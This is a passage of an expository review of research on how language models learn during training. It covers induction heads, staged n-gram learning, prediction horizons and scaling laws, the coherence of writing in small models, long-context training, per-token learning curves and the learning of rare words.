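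The researchers call these solutions *near*-stationary because the slope reaches zero only with infinitely long sequences and infinitely large weights. The theorem implies that training will be slow if it gets close to such a solution. It doesn't establish that training must go there or how long it will stay.

In their small experiment, each sequence had 32 tokens from a vocabulary of five symbols, and each symbol depended on the previous two. The two heads in the first layer initially attended evenly to all earlier tokens. At the next plateau, both attended to the previous token, and the model predicted like an in-context bigram model. Near the end, one head shifted to the token two places back, and the model became a trigram model. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) analyses a related case theoretically and finds a sharp transition from a 4-gram solution to an induction head.

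### What decides which pattern comes next

The theorem explains the pauses better than it explains their order. In Varre and colleagues' sequences, the token two places back is as informative as the previous one, and under some assumptions a solution that used only that token would also be a stationary point. In real language, though, nearby words usually matter more, which could be enough to explain why networks fit short n-grams first.

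Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, tested this on sequences in which they set the importance of each position. The next token depended on the previous twelve, in three groups of four that differed in how strongly they influenced it. A transformer with a single attention layer and three heads learned the groups from most to least influential. At step 60, all three heads attended mainly to the most influential group. By step 300, one head had moved to the second most influential group, and by step 1,000 each head attended to a different group.

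The staged pattern also appeared when the researchers reversed the order of importance, so it doesn't require the nearest tokens to matter most. When all three groups were equally important, the model learned one first and then the other two together. With less training data, the model went through fewer stages. When trained on 600 samples, it put most of its attention on the first two groups and almost ignored the third. These results suggest that learning n-grams of rising length is a special case of learning the most useful positions first.

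The rules in this experiment were the same in every sequence, so the network learned fixed statistics of its training text without an induction head. Plateaus and sudden drops therefore don't prove that a network has acquired a procedure for reading the passage, because it can also learn a table of longer n-grams in jumps.

Not all sequences produce stages. In *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026) trained transformers to predict the last token of four-token sequences from random grammars. In a dense grammar, where each symbol can expand in many ways, the loss first fell to the best value a bigram model could reach. It stayed there while training time increased roughly a thousandfold, before the network began to use the first two tokens. In a sparse grammar, where each symbol has only a few likely expansions, the loss fell to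 its final level in a single drop, even though the first two tokens contributed relatively more information than in the dense grammar.

Doubling the vocabulary slowed learning much more in the dense grammar than in the sparse one. In the dense grammar, the time to learn the bigram stage doubled, and the time to learn the rest rose about eightfold. In the sparse grammar, the whole learning time rose by a factor of only about 1.4. Natural language probably contains both dense and sparse patterns, so a network may learn some phrases whole while it is still at the bigram stage for others. The experiment doesn't test this, and its four-token sequences are much shorter than a paragraph.

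### The same transition in models of real text

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training on real text. To measure in-context learning, they compared the loss at the 500th token of a passage with the loss at the 50th. The difference was less than 0.22 bits until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. By 5 billion tokens it had reached about 0.58 bits, and it stayed there in models of very different sizes. Induction heads formed over the same period, and the average loss showed a small bump.

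Several tests support a causal link between induction heads and in-context learning, at least in small models. One-layer transformers had no induction heads, no bump and little in-context learning. When the researchers changed the design so that one layer could combine information about a token and its predecessor, the one-layer models showed the transition too, and deeper models went through it earlier. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues call the evidence for large models correlational because they had no removal experiments for them and only 15 checkpoints per run. Another ability that requires several layers could have developed at the same time.

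In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better during the transition at predicting the end of "Dursleys" where the name had occurred before. But they became worse at predicting *Potter* at the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because *Dursley* had followed both earlier uses of *Mrs*. In Chang and colleagues' measurements, this worse prediction would count towards forgettability, even though the model has gained an ability.

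The word "gradual" does not fit this transition well. It comes after networks have fitted short n-grams and affects many kinds of text within a narrow window, about 1 to 2% of the way through training for the large models. Later training could still be gradual, and the change barely shows in the average loss. But the plateaus are clear on the artificial sequences, probably because there is only one pattern to learn at a time and no other learning to smooth out the average.

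The timing doesn't transfer well to large models either. Fittschen and colleagues' small networks formed induction heads much sooner, and in Baherwani and colleagues' experiments the timing of similar abilities varied from run to run. The artificial experiments are more useful for learning which components a network needs, and why its progress may pause before it has them, than for predicting when the change will happen in a large model.

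### Tables and procedures in one network

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied the individual heads of a two-layer, attention-only transformer trained on part of The Pile. The model went through a bigram stage, then a stage of longer n-grams and skip-grams, which the researchers group as multigrams. It then formed heads that attend to the previous token, and finally induction heads.

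The researchers measured how precisely each head's weights must be set to keep the loss low. A head that stores many separate facts about the training text should need more precision than one that follows a simple rule. In the second layer, the heads that needed more precision tended to store more multigrams, such as common phrases. Those that needed less followed simple rules, such as copying or matching brackets. Only two of the eight heads in that layer were induction heads. The researchers classify the other six as multigram heads, though some of these match brackets.

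Results from this one small network support both readings of the later stages. Much of what it learns after bigrams is a larger table, including longer phrases and combinations with gaps. But it also learns a copying rule that works for names it has never seen. The method's numbers may not be exact, although Wang and colleagues have reason to trust the ranking of the heads. The network was also very small and had no feed-forward layers, which is where Bietti and colleagues' model stored its corpus bigrams, so a standard transformer could divide the work differently.

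In larger models, two groups have used crosscoders to track features through training. A feature is a direction in a network's internal activity that responds to a particular kind of text, such as plural nouns. A crosscoder is a separate network that describes several checkpoints with one shared set of features, so researchers can see when each feature appears and how strong it becomes.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied this method to 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models. Most features that emerged during training began to form around step 1,000, and most features' directions before that point were nearly unrelated to their directions after it. Pythia's loss on bigram text stops rising at about the same time. Ge and colleagues describe the change as a shift from a statistical learning phase to a feature learning phase.

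In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token arose mainly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which respond when an earlier token reappears and help predict what followed it, arose mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order fits the two-layer mechanism, since the second head depends on the first one's labels. But 10,000 steps is about 21 billion tokens, well after the window that Olsson and colleagues found. The two studies used different models, and Olsson and colleagues measured heads that copy random tokens, while the Pythia study measured features in a single middle layer. The basic mechanism may form early, and the network may then go on developing more specialized uses for it.

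Some features appeared abruptly and others strengthened slowly, and most lasted for a large part of training. Features with more complex meanings tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31 across 100 features that another language model rated for complexity.

Besides longer tables and copying rules, networks learn features that respond to whole groups of words. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, studied the features that help models make a verb agree with its subject. In Pythia-1B, accuracy rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to over 90% at 4 billion. At 1 billion tokens, many of the important features detected particular tokens or word pieces, such as "-ans". By 4 billion, there were features for whole groups, such as plural nouns for people. Features for prepositions and for nouns formed from verbs became more important after accuracy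 had stopped improving. Models from two other families, OLMo and BLOOM, also moved from specific to more general features.

Grammatical categories let a network apply what it has learned about one phrase to similar phrases, which counting can't do. Bayazit and colleagues caution that labelling features is partly subjective, that features from very early checkpoints are harder to interpret, and that their estimates of each feature's importance don't strictly establish causation. The early "-ans" detectors may therefore be only the part that people can recognize of what the network has learned by then.

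## Models trained on growing amounts of text: longer context and coherent writing

A network that can copy from a passage and group words into categories should be able to use text from much further back than a table of n-gram counts could. How far back seems to depend on how much text it has trained on. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, derived a formula for this distance, which they call the prediction horizon, and tested it on small transformers. Their account is a rival to "n-grams first, then the tail" because it has only one process, in which models can use longer context as they train on more text.

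### What a longer context is worth

The researchers measured a separate loss for each context length. L_n is a model's average surprisal when it predicts the next token from the previous n tokens. L_n can't fall below the conditional entropy, H_n, which is the average surprisal of a perfect predictor given the same n tokens. For example, H_1 is the loss of a perfect bigram model, and H_4 is the loss of a perfect 5-gram model. H_n depends only on the text, and it falls as n grows because more context never makes a perfect predictor worse.

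Counts are too sparse to measure H_n for long contexts, so Cagnetta and colleagues used the losses of trained models as estimates. As they added training text, the losses at short context lengths settled towards a fixed curve. As in Das and colleagues' comparison, networks of different designs agreed on this curve, and so did a model that counts longest matches. The curve falls more and more slowly:

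H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

H_∞ is the surprisal that would remain with an unlimited context, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent γ (gamma) measures how quickly the loss falls toward H_∞ as the context grows. If γ is 0.325, as in one of the text collections studied, doubling the context removes 20% of the loss above H_∞.

### How far back a model can look

A distant token is only useful if the model can find out what it predicts, and the training text may not contain enough evidence for that. Suppose *dragon* and *princess* each make up one token in 1,000. If they had nothing to do with each other, *princess* would stand exactly ten places after *dragon* at one position in a million. Suppose it really does so at five positions in a million. The correlation between the two words at that distance is the difference, four in a million:

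correlation = P(*dragon*, then *princess* ten tokens later) − P(*dragon*) × P(*princess*)

In a million tokens of text, the pair will appear about five times, give or take two, which is hard to distinguish from luck. In 100 million tokens, it will appear about 500 times, give or take 22, when chance alone would give 100. The random error in the measured frequency shrinks as 1/√P, where P is the number of training tokens, so a hundred times as much text makes the error ten times smaller.

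Cagnetta and colleagues calculated these correlations for all pairs from a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. For each distance n they took the strongest overall pattern in the table of correlations (its largest singular value). Its strength fades with distance roughly as n^(−β). The prediction horizon is the distance at which this signal sinks to the level of the random error:

horizon^(−β) ∝ P^(−1/2), so horizon ∝ P^(1/(2β))

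If a model can use tokens only up to the horizon, the best loss it can reach is the floor for a context of that length. Putting the horizon in place of n in the entropy formula gives:

loss above H_∞ ∝ horizon^(−γ) ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

This last step assumes that a model quickly learns to use the context within its horizon well, so most of its remaining loss comes from what lies beyond it. The researchers checked this for contexts of up to 12 tokens. Once the training text was at least ten times larger than the formula requires for a given context length, the loss at that length approached its estimated floor faster than the overall loss fell.

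They trained GPT-2-style models on TinyStories, the machine-written children's stories that Nguyen also used, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The two exponents predict how steeply the loss should fall as the amount of text grows, with no further adjustment:

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ (entropy) | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| β (correlations) | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted slope, γ/(2β) | 0.185 (0.172 to 0.198) | 0.141 (0.116 to 0.166) |
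| Observed slope, five smallest amounts of text | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Observed slope, all amounts used in the fit | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Growth in text that doubles the horizon, 2^(2β) | 3.4 times | 3.7 times |

Doubling the horizon therefore takes about 3.5 times as much text, and extending it tenfold takes roughly 60 to 75 times as much. For WikiText, the stated error in β puts the factor for doubling between 2.9 and 4.6.

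The slopes agree well, though on TinyStories the agreement worsens as the fit includes more text. Cagnetta and colleagues expect such a deviation once the horizon approaches the model's maximum context length. Both exponents are estimated over short ranges. For WikiText, γ comes from the first three points of the entropy curve, and β from distances of up to 32 tokens, beyond which correlations decay at a different rate. Also, γ is estimated from the losses of trained models, so only β is measured from the text alone.

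A stricter test uses the separate losses for each context length. If the account is right, the loss curve for a context of 16 tokens should repeat at 32 tokens, but with more text and a lower minimum loss. On TinyStories, the loss at 32 tokens after training on 3.4 times as much text should be 0.80 times the loss at 16 tokens. The same rule should connect every pair of lengths, so the curves should all coincide if, for each context length n, we divide the amount of text by n^(2β) and multiply the loss by n^γ. The curves matched closely on both collections, and the match got worse when the researchers moved β outside its measured range. The exception was the Llama-style models, whose curves matched best with a β of about 0.65, well below the measured 0.88. The researchers don't explain this difference.

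### One process instead of two stages

If the context a model can use simply lengthens as training continues, n-gram learning never gives way to a different kind of learning. The bigram and trigram stages are the early part of this process, when the model uses only the previous one or two tokens. The same process later extends to 20 tokens and then to 200. On this view, models learn some patterns late because those patterns depend on distant tokens, not because they are rare.

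The two descriptions can still overlap. In the fastlane advertisement, the word *lane* is an unlikely continuation that also depends on something further back. If most of the benefit of a longer context goes to tokens like this, "refining the tail" and "lengthening the context" partly describe the same improvement. Cagnetta and colleagues averaged over all tokens, so their curves don't show which ones benefit.

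A steadily growing horizon does not rule out the sudden formation of induction heads that Olsson and colleagues observed, either. The horizon depends on when the text contains enough evidence for a pattern, whereas the plateaus in the artificial sequences occurred because training was slow to use evidence that was already there.

A model with a horizon of a few dozen tokens is very different from an n-gram table, even though the researchers call L_n an "n-gram loss". Liu and colleagues' index of 360 billion tokens could typically match only the last six tokens of a new document, while the small transformers had horizons of a few tens of tokens after training on far less text. Cagnetta and colleagues expect n-gram models and shallow networks to violate the assumption that learning is fast inside the horizon, because the number of contexts grows too quickly for them.

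In *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025) used an artificial language to study how a network can learn from so little data. Each symbol in the language expands into one of m interchangeable short strings of lower-level symbols, which expand in turn down to the visible text. Interchangeable strings occur in the same contexts, so a network can recognize them by their correlations with other tokens, treat them as one unit, and then learn correlations between these larger units.

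Each further level takes about m times as many examples. If m is 4 and every symbol expands into two, going from sentences of 8 tokens to sentences of 16 takes four times as much data. The number of different sentences that one starting symbol can produce rises from 16,384 to about 1.1 billion, and a table would have to list them all. Favero and colleagues trained networks to repair corrupted sentences. The networks needed roughly the predicted amount of data and learned the short-range rules first. Real languages are much less regular, but the noun and verb categories that Bayazit and colleagues found in Pythia are groupings of this general kind.

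### A single run through time

Cagnetta and colleagues trained a separate model for each amount of text and searched for the best learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the text each time. Most of the GPT-2-style models could make between 8 and 20 passes. In an ordinary run, by contrast, a model that has processed its first ten million tokens has usually trained on each passage only once, at a learning rate that suits a much longer run, and it may not have learned everything it could from those tokens. The experiment shows what a model can learn from a given amount of text, which is only indirect evidence about the order of learning within one run.

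Two groups have tracked the loss at different context lengths during a single training run. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on sequences of 2,048 tokens. Its loss at short context lengths quickly came close to its final value, while its loss at long ones improved much more slowly, as we would expect if the model learns to use longer contexts as training continues. They describe the effect as small but significant.

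Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Scaling Law for Large Language Models*, found a limit to it. They trained models with 468 million and 1.2 billion weights on 400 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every billion. The first token of each 1,024-token sequence has almost no context and the last has over a thousand tokens of it. At nearly every checkpoint, one simple curve described the loss at position i:

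loss at position i = a₀ / (1 + a₁ × (i − 1)) + a₂

Here a₂ is the level the loss approaches late in the sequence, a₀ is the gap between the first token's loss and that level, and a₁ sets how quickly the gap closes. All three changed during the first two-fifths of training. After that, a₀ and a₁ stayed roughly constant and only a₂ kept falling, so the model improved by the same amount at every position. If the model were still learning to use longer contexts, late positions should have improved more than early ones.

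These results can be reconciled. Scheibner and colleagues trained on at least a hundred times less text than the large laboratories use, or no more than about 40 billion tokens. That is well within the first 160 billion tokens of Xiong and colleagues' runs, when the curve was still changing shape. The models may also have reached the limit of their context. On WikiText, which has about 100 million words, the horizon was around 30 tokens. If it kept growing at the same rate, then after about 80 billion tokens of training it would reach 1,024 tokens, the most that a model reading 1,024 tokens at a time can use.

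That calculation is very rough, because β may not stay the same over such distances. Scheibner and colleagues measured how strongly characters in web pages depend on one another at increasing distances. The dependence fell sharply over the first five to ten characters, then very slowly out to thousands. If tokens behave similarly, the horizon would grow much faster at long range than predicted from the WikiText figures, and a single formula wouldn't fit both a sentence and a whole document.

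### From grammar to consistent stories

A model that predicts well from a long context does not necessarily write well. When it writes, it has to continue from its own earlier sentences, including its mistakes, which it never does in pre-training. In the GPT-2 samples from Chang and colleagues, sentences become coherent over training, but the samples are too short to show much about stories or arguments.

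Eldan and Li (2023), in *TinyStories*, scored somewhat longer pieces of writing. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write stories of a few paragraphs using only words that a child of three or four would know, and trained small transformers on them. Each model then completed each of about 50 story openings ten times, and GPT-4 marked the completions out of ten for grammar, creativity and consistency with the opening. As training went on, the grammar score levelled off before the other two.

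Scores for finished models of different sizes point the same way. Width here is how many numbers the network uses to represent each token:

| Model | Grammar | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Width 64, 12 layers | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| Width 128, 2 layers | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| Width 128, 12 layers | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| Width 768, 8 layers | 8.6 | 9.3 |
| GPT-4 | 8.8 | 9.9 |
| GPT-2 small, trained on web text | 5.4 | 4.3 |

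At a width of 128, ten extra layers raised the consistency score by 2.4 points and the grammar score by only 0.8. Eldan and Li conclude that depth matters more for keeping to the story than for grammar. One of their smallest models, with 2.5 million weights, wrote a story in which almost every phrase is normal English, but the story mixes up who is rescuing whom. A girl is stuck at the top of a wall after her ladder falls, and a park ranger offers to help her "get out of the ladder". By the end, the girl tells the ranger she is glad she could help.

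The early levelling-off of grammar scores is weaker evidence than it seems. GPT-4 gave its own stories only 8.8 for grammar, so the small models had little room to improve on 8.6, whereas their consistency scores could rise almost to 10. The order might also differ in ordinary text, where grammar is harder and sentences are longer.

Eldan and Li also write that models of around 125 million weights, including GPT-2 small, can rarely produce consistent English "beyond a few words even after extensive training". Chang and colleagues report that models of almost the same size write coherent text over several sentences, but they tested them differently. They sampled at a temperature of 0.3, which strongly favors a model's most probable words, while Eldan and Li used a temperature of 1 and asked for a story that fits its opening. When models seem to start writing coherently depends a good deal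 on who is judging and how the text was sampled.

Favero and colleagues measured correlations in the text their model wrote instead of using a judge. They trained a masked diffusion model with 165 million weights on ten billion tokens of web pages. Such a model learns to fill in hidden tokens, and it writes by starting with every token hidden and revealing them in stages, not from left to right. They generated about a million tokens at each of several checkpoints and calculated how strongly tokens were correlated at each distance from one another.

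Until about 70 million tokens of training, the tokens in the generated text were no more correlated than randomly sampled ones. Correlations then appeared between neighbouring tokens, and later between increasingly distant ones. After a billion tokens, the model wrote "I sort came to smile around, because I was in China okay", where short groups of words fit together but the sentence as a whole doesn't. After ten billion, it wrote a long, mostly grammatical sentence that made little sense and ended "in his cell because it was my game against Juventus".

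This is probably the most direct published evidence of coherence lengthening during a single training run, and it fits the idea of a growing horizon. But distant tokens can be correlated because a passage stays on one topic or repeats a name, so the correlation doesn't show that the passage makes sense. The final sample suggests that the model's passages often didn't make sense. Writing may also develop on a different schedule in models trained on next-token prediction.

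### Documents of many pages

There is little direct evidence on long documents. The studies that examine writing at successive checkpoints look at passages of no more than a few paragraphs, and those that cover whole books measure prediction rather than writing. None of them shows when in pre-training a model can first write a coherent chapter or report.

There is still something to learn at that scale. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) tested four trained models, with 8 to 70 billion weights, on increasing amounts of context from books and scientific papers. Every doubling of the context lowered the loss, with no sign of a plateau up to about 131,000 tokens, although each doubling helped 17 to 23% less than the one before. This corresponds to a γ between 0.27 and 0.38, close to what Cagnetta and colleagues measured over a handful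 of tokens. The entropy half of Cagnetta and colleagues' formula therefore seems to hold far beyond the range in which they tested it, but the correlation half remains untested there.

Lufkin and colleagues also cut the earlier text into chunks and shuffled all but the last one. The context then helped less, so the models were using more than just the vocabulary of distant text. Computer code and formal proofs didn't follow the same curve.

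The training schedule of current models complicates the question of when they learn to use long contexts. Training on long sequences takes a lot of compute, so developers usually pre-train on short ones and add a stage with long documents near the end. If a model handles long documents only late in training, this may be because its earlier training included none. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) describes models that received this extra stage at different points in a run of two trillion tokens. With ten billion tokens of long text, they reached useful performance on contexts of 64,000 tokens even when the extension came after only 70 billion tokens of ordinary pre-training. Much of what a model needs for long contexts must therefore be in place early. A context may still be too long for the amount of training text. In *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, Shi, Ma and colleagues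 (2025) argue that the size of the training set determines an optimal context length, which is roughly in line with a horizon that grows with P.

Models improve gradually once the long-document stage begins. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, picked out tokens in government reports that a reference model predicted well from the full document but badly from a nearby stretch of about 4,000 tokens. They trained models of five sizes on sequences of 32,000 tokens, and the loss on the selected tokens fell smoothly as a power of the amount of long text. In a model with 1.2 billion weights, scores on tests of long-context use were still rising after about 100 billion tokens of this training. The loss can't follow the fitted formula forever, because the formula eventually gives a value below zero.

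## Learning curves of single tokens in larger models: is later learning gradual, and is it about the tail?

The loss on long documents falls smoothly, but it is an average over many thousands of tokens, so it can hide sudden changes in the loss on single tokens. Chang and colleagues saw such changes in their small GPT-2 models. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* looks for them in much larger models by fitting a separate curve to every token in a fixed set of test passages.

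### A step for every token

The researchers carried out more than 110 training runs on a mixture of Chinese and English web pages, books, scientific papers, mathematics and code. In the longest, they trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 300 billion tokens. This run matters most here because it is the only one in which they followed tokens through a single course of training. In another 60 runs, they compared models of about 400 million to 6 billion weights after 10 billion tokens each, and in 50 more they varied the amount of text for a 290-million-weight model.

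For each token, they fitted this curve:

loss at step t = final level + drop × [1 − σ(sharpness × (t − learning time))]

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The fitted loss therefore starts on a plateau, falls, and ends on a lower plateau. The learning time is the step at which half of the drop has happened. The sharpness sets how long the fall takes: the middle 80% of it lasts 4.4/sharpness steps. With a learning time of 50,000 and a sharpness of 0.002, most of the fall happens between steps 48,900 and 51,100. The drop can also be negative, so the same curve can describe forgetting.

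According to these fits, tokens differ mainly in when their learning curves fall. Late falls took about as many steps as early ones. The learning times followed a power law, with many tokens learned early and fewer and fewer later. The curves of example tokens also fell at similar steps in three runs with different random seeds. The researchers kept the learning rate constant after the first tenth of training, so a declining learning rate can't explain the late falls.

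### How sudden steps add up to a smooth curve

Suppose every token drops from 10 bits to 2 in a single training step, and that from step 100 onwards the share of tokens still waiting for their drop is 10/√t. The average loss is then 2 + 80/√t:

| Step | Tokens not yet learned | Average loss (bits) | Tokens per million that drop at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 10 | about 5,000 |
| 400 | 50% | 6 | 625 |
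| 1,600 | 25% | 4 | 78 |
| 6,400 | 12.5% | 3 | 10 |
| 25,600 | 6.25% | 2.5 | 1 |

The part of the loss above 2 bits follows a power law with an exponent of −1/2, so it halves whenever the number of training steps quadruples. No single drop is visible on a plot. At step 400, the 625 tokens that drop together lower the average loss by only 0.005 bits.

The Xiaohongshu researchers checked whether real loss curves arise this way. They replaced each token's drop in loss with the same average drop, shifted it to the time that token was learned, and added up the results. The sum closely matched the rate at which the real loss declined. In four small models with different text mixtures and tokenizers, the same method explained 95.5 to 98.8% of the variation in that rate.

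This doesn't explain why learning times should follow a power law. An earlier answer comes from Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They supposed that a network learns separate facts and skills, which they call quanta, and that each one is either learned or not. If the k-th most useful quantum helps with a share of predictions proportional to 1/k^(1+α), and the time needed to learn it is inversely proportional to that share, then:

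time to learn quantum k ∝ k^(1+α)

quanta learned after S steps ∝ S^(1/(1+α))

remaining loss ∝ S^(−α/(1+α))

With α = 1, the tenth quantum is a hundred times rarer than the first and takes a hundred times as long to learn. The remaining loss falls as a power law with exponent −1/2, as in the table.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed such a law. Each subtask's loss plateaued and then dropped, at a different time for each subtask, while the overall loss declined smoothly. They also compared the losses of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens of real text. The loss on a few tokens improved abruptly at one size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. This could mean that most predictions need several quanta. But Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network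 learns is discrete, and they concede that it may be simpler to treat the improvement as smooth.

### Does the fit assume its own answer?

The newer study found one main fall per token partly because the sigmoid it fits to each token's loss allows only one. If a token improves at two separate times, the fit shows either one broad fall or only the larger of the two. The fit also assigns a learning time to a token that improves steadily. If a token's loss declined in a straight line from 8 bits to 4 over 100,000 steps, the best sigmoid would be very broad and centred at step 50,000, although nothing special happened at that step.

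The researchers found that the average falls for seven kinds of text, such as code and general web pages, had a similarity of at least 0.999 out of 1. This is also less of a discovery than it seems, because every sigmoid has the same shape once we adjust its position, height and width. Sigmoids would look alike after averaging even if the raw curves did not.

The sigmoid fit could have made late falls much broader than early ones, but it didn't. The average of all the fitted curves also followed the real loss closely, so the sigmoids can't be wrong in the same way for most tokens. But errors that differ from token to token would cancel in that average. A fairer test would fit a rival curve, such as a power law, to the same tokens and compare the errors. The researchers rejected power laws for single tokens by inspecting examples, and they plotted 50 raw curves from across training that they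 had picked for their clear signal.

They also tested whether learning times are useful in practice. They trained a 290-million-weight model and estimated learning times for a billion tokens of possible training text. They ranked the passages by how many of their tokens had learning times between steps 2,000 and 3,800. When they resumed training at step 2,000 with more of the top-ranked passages and fewer of the bottom-ranked ones, the validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mixture.

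This shows that learning times contain information about what a model is ready to learn, so they are probably not an artefact of the fit. It doesn't show that the learning is sudden, because passages that improve gradually between steps 2,000 and 3,800 would be just as useful during that stretch. The researchers got about the same gain, a speedup of 1.12 times, with a second method that predicted each passage's loss with a smooth power law.

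The clearest step-like learning curves come from an artificial task in which a small transformer worked out chains of additions, subtractions and multiplications. The researchers measured the loss only on the final answer. For each problem, the loss stayed near the level of guessing, then fell within a limited stretch of training and ended near zero. Adding extra problems that the model was about to learn made the loss fall earlier but no more steeply. This task favours sudden learning, though, because an arithmetic problem has only one right answer, while most words in a sentence have several reasonable alternatives.

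### Sudden changes inside a smooth curve

A single token could also depend on several sudden changes that together look gradual. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tried to separate them. At each training step, all the weights move at once. Their method splits this movement into several directions and estimates how much of the change in a token's loss comes from each:

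change in loss from one direction ≈ slope of the loss in that direction × distance moved in it

A small correction accounts for the curvature of the loss. Adding up these changes over training gives each token one learning curve per direction.

They first tried this on a three-layer model that added three-digit numbers. Grouping the output digits by their ordinary loss curves reflected each digit's position, but not whether the sum involved carrying a 1. In the purest group, only 51% of the digits required a carry. Grouping by the separate curves produced a group in which 97% did. About a third of these groups changed most sharply after the overall loss had flattened, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary curves.

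In a three-layer model of English Wikipedia, the groups corresponded to grammatical patterns, such as *to* and *from* after the first clause of a sentence. Their curves in single directions changed suddenly at various times, but their ordinary loss curves were smooth except very early in training. This is hard to reconcile with a clear step in the total loss of every token. However, the models had at most 40 million weights, and Kangaslahti and colleagues plotted averages over groups, which could hide steps in the loss of single tokens.

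Their method is also somewhat biased towards finding breakthroughs, because it locates the point where a curve speeds up most, and even a gentle curve has one. For each direction, they also discarded the tokens whose loss rose, about half of them. Their separation of the carrying skill is more convincing than their count of hidden breakthroughs, because they knew in advance which digits needed a carry.

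The average loss therefore falls gradually, apart from the short window in which induction heads form. It is doubtful that single tokens are also learned gradually. Many seem to be learned mostly within a period that is short compared with the whole run, but it is unclear whether that period is one event, several, or just the steepest part of a continuous improvement.

### Rare words

In the long Xiaohongshu run, the researchers grouped tokens by their frequency in the corpus and found that rarer tokens were learned later on average, with small fluctuations. Tokens in books, papers and general web pages were learned earliest on average, and tokens in code were learned latest.

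The centre of a sigmoid is also a halfway mark, so the objection to Chang and colleagues' age of acquisition applies here too. Part of the trend follows from the definition, but the definition can't easily explain learning times that fall tens of thousands of steps after the unigram stage.

Another reason for models to learn rare words late is that the training text contains few examples of each. According to Zipf's law, the frequency of the k-th most common word is roughly proportional to 1/k, so the thousandth word is a thousand times rarer than the first. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words that follows this law exactly, each word beyond the first 10,000 makes up less than one in 114,000 words of text. Together, though, these words make up 14% of the text, so a model still has to learn them to predict text well.

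Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, calculated how long this takes in a very simple model. For each pair of words, the model has one weight, which is the predicted probability that the second word follows the first. The weights start at zero, and training reduces the squared error of the predictions instead of their surprisal.

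In gradient descent, each weight moves in proportion to the slope of the loss, which is the frequency of the first word times the remaining error. If the first word has rank k, the share of the error that remains after t steps is:

remaining share = (1 − 1/k)^t

Sign descent moves every weight by the same fixed amount and uses the slope only to choose the direction. It is a simplified version of Adam, the usual optimizer for language models. Suppose a word has a 20% chance of coming next and sign descent changes each weight by 0.001 per step:

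| Rank of the preceding word | Gradient descent: half the error gone | Gradient descent: 99% gone | Sign descent: half gone | Sign descent: 99% gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 steps | 44 steps | 100 steps | 198 steps |
| 1,000 | 693 steps | 4,603 steps | 100 steps | 198 steps |
| 10,000 | 6,932 steps | 46,050 steps | 100 steps | 198 steps |

The tail that is learned last differs between the two methods. Gradient descent is slow to learn everything that follows a rare word, whether or not it is a likely continuation. Sign descent is unaffected by how rare the preceding word is, and a weight reaches a probability of 0.002 in two steps. But weights then keep jumping back and forth. A weight whose true probability is 0.0001 alternates between 0 and 0.001, so unlikely continuations stay inaccurate until the step size shrinks.

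For a vocabulary of 50,000 words, Kunstner and Bach's formulas imply that gradient descent removes half of the avoidable loss in about 110 steps but needs roughly 8,500 steps to remove 90%. Sign descent with a well-chosen step size removes 90% in about 260 steps. On real web text with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, both methods came close to the predicted curves.

These calculations assume that every step uses the whole corpus. Kunstner and Bach did not analyse ordinary training, where each step uses a small batch that contains no examples of most rare words. No optimizer can learn from examples that haven't appeared yet. Under Zipf's law, a continuation that follows the 10,000th most common word once in every 10,000 occurrences appears about once in a billion words. In this model, "rare" describes the preceding word, whereas the Xiaohongshu researchers sorted tokens by the frequency of the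 word to be predicted. The model therefore explains why predictions after rare words can be slow to learn, but only indirectly why rare tokens themselves can be.

### Unlikely continuations

It is harder to check whether models learn the right probabilities for unlikely continuations, because nobody knows the true probabilities in English. LeBrun and colleagues avoided this problem with their artificial language, and they also tracked the errors through training. A model trained repeatedly on the same million sentences had learned their probabilities almost exactly after about five passes, with likely and unlikely sentences learned at about the same time. On new sentences, its probabilities stayed too low, and the gap between likely and unlikely ones hardly changed. When models got fresh sentences throughout training, up to 30 million, the errors shrank at first and then levelled off for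 most of the range.

The gap in error between improbable sentences and the others didn't close, though it should have if late training mainly refined the tail. This evidence is limited because the probabilities of whole sentences don't separate rare words from unlikely continuations.

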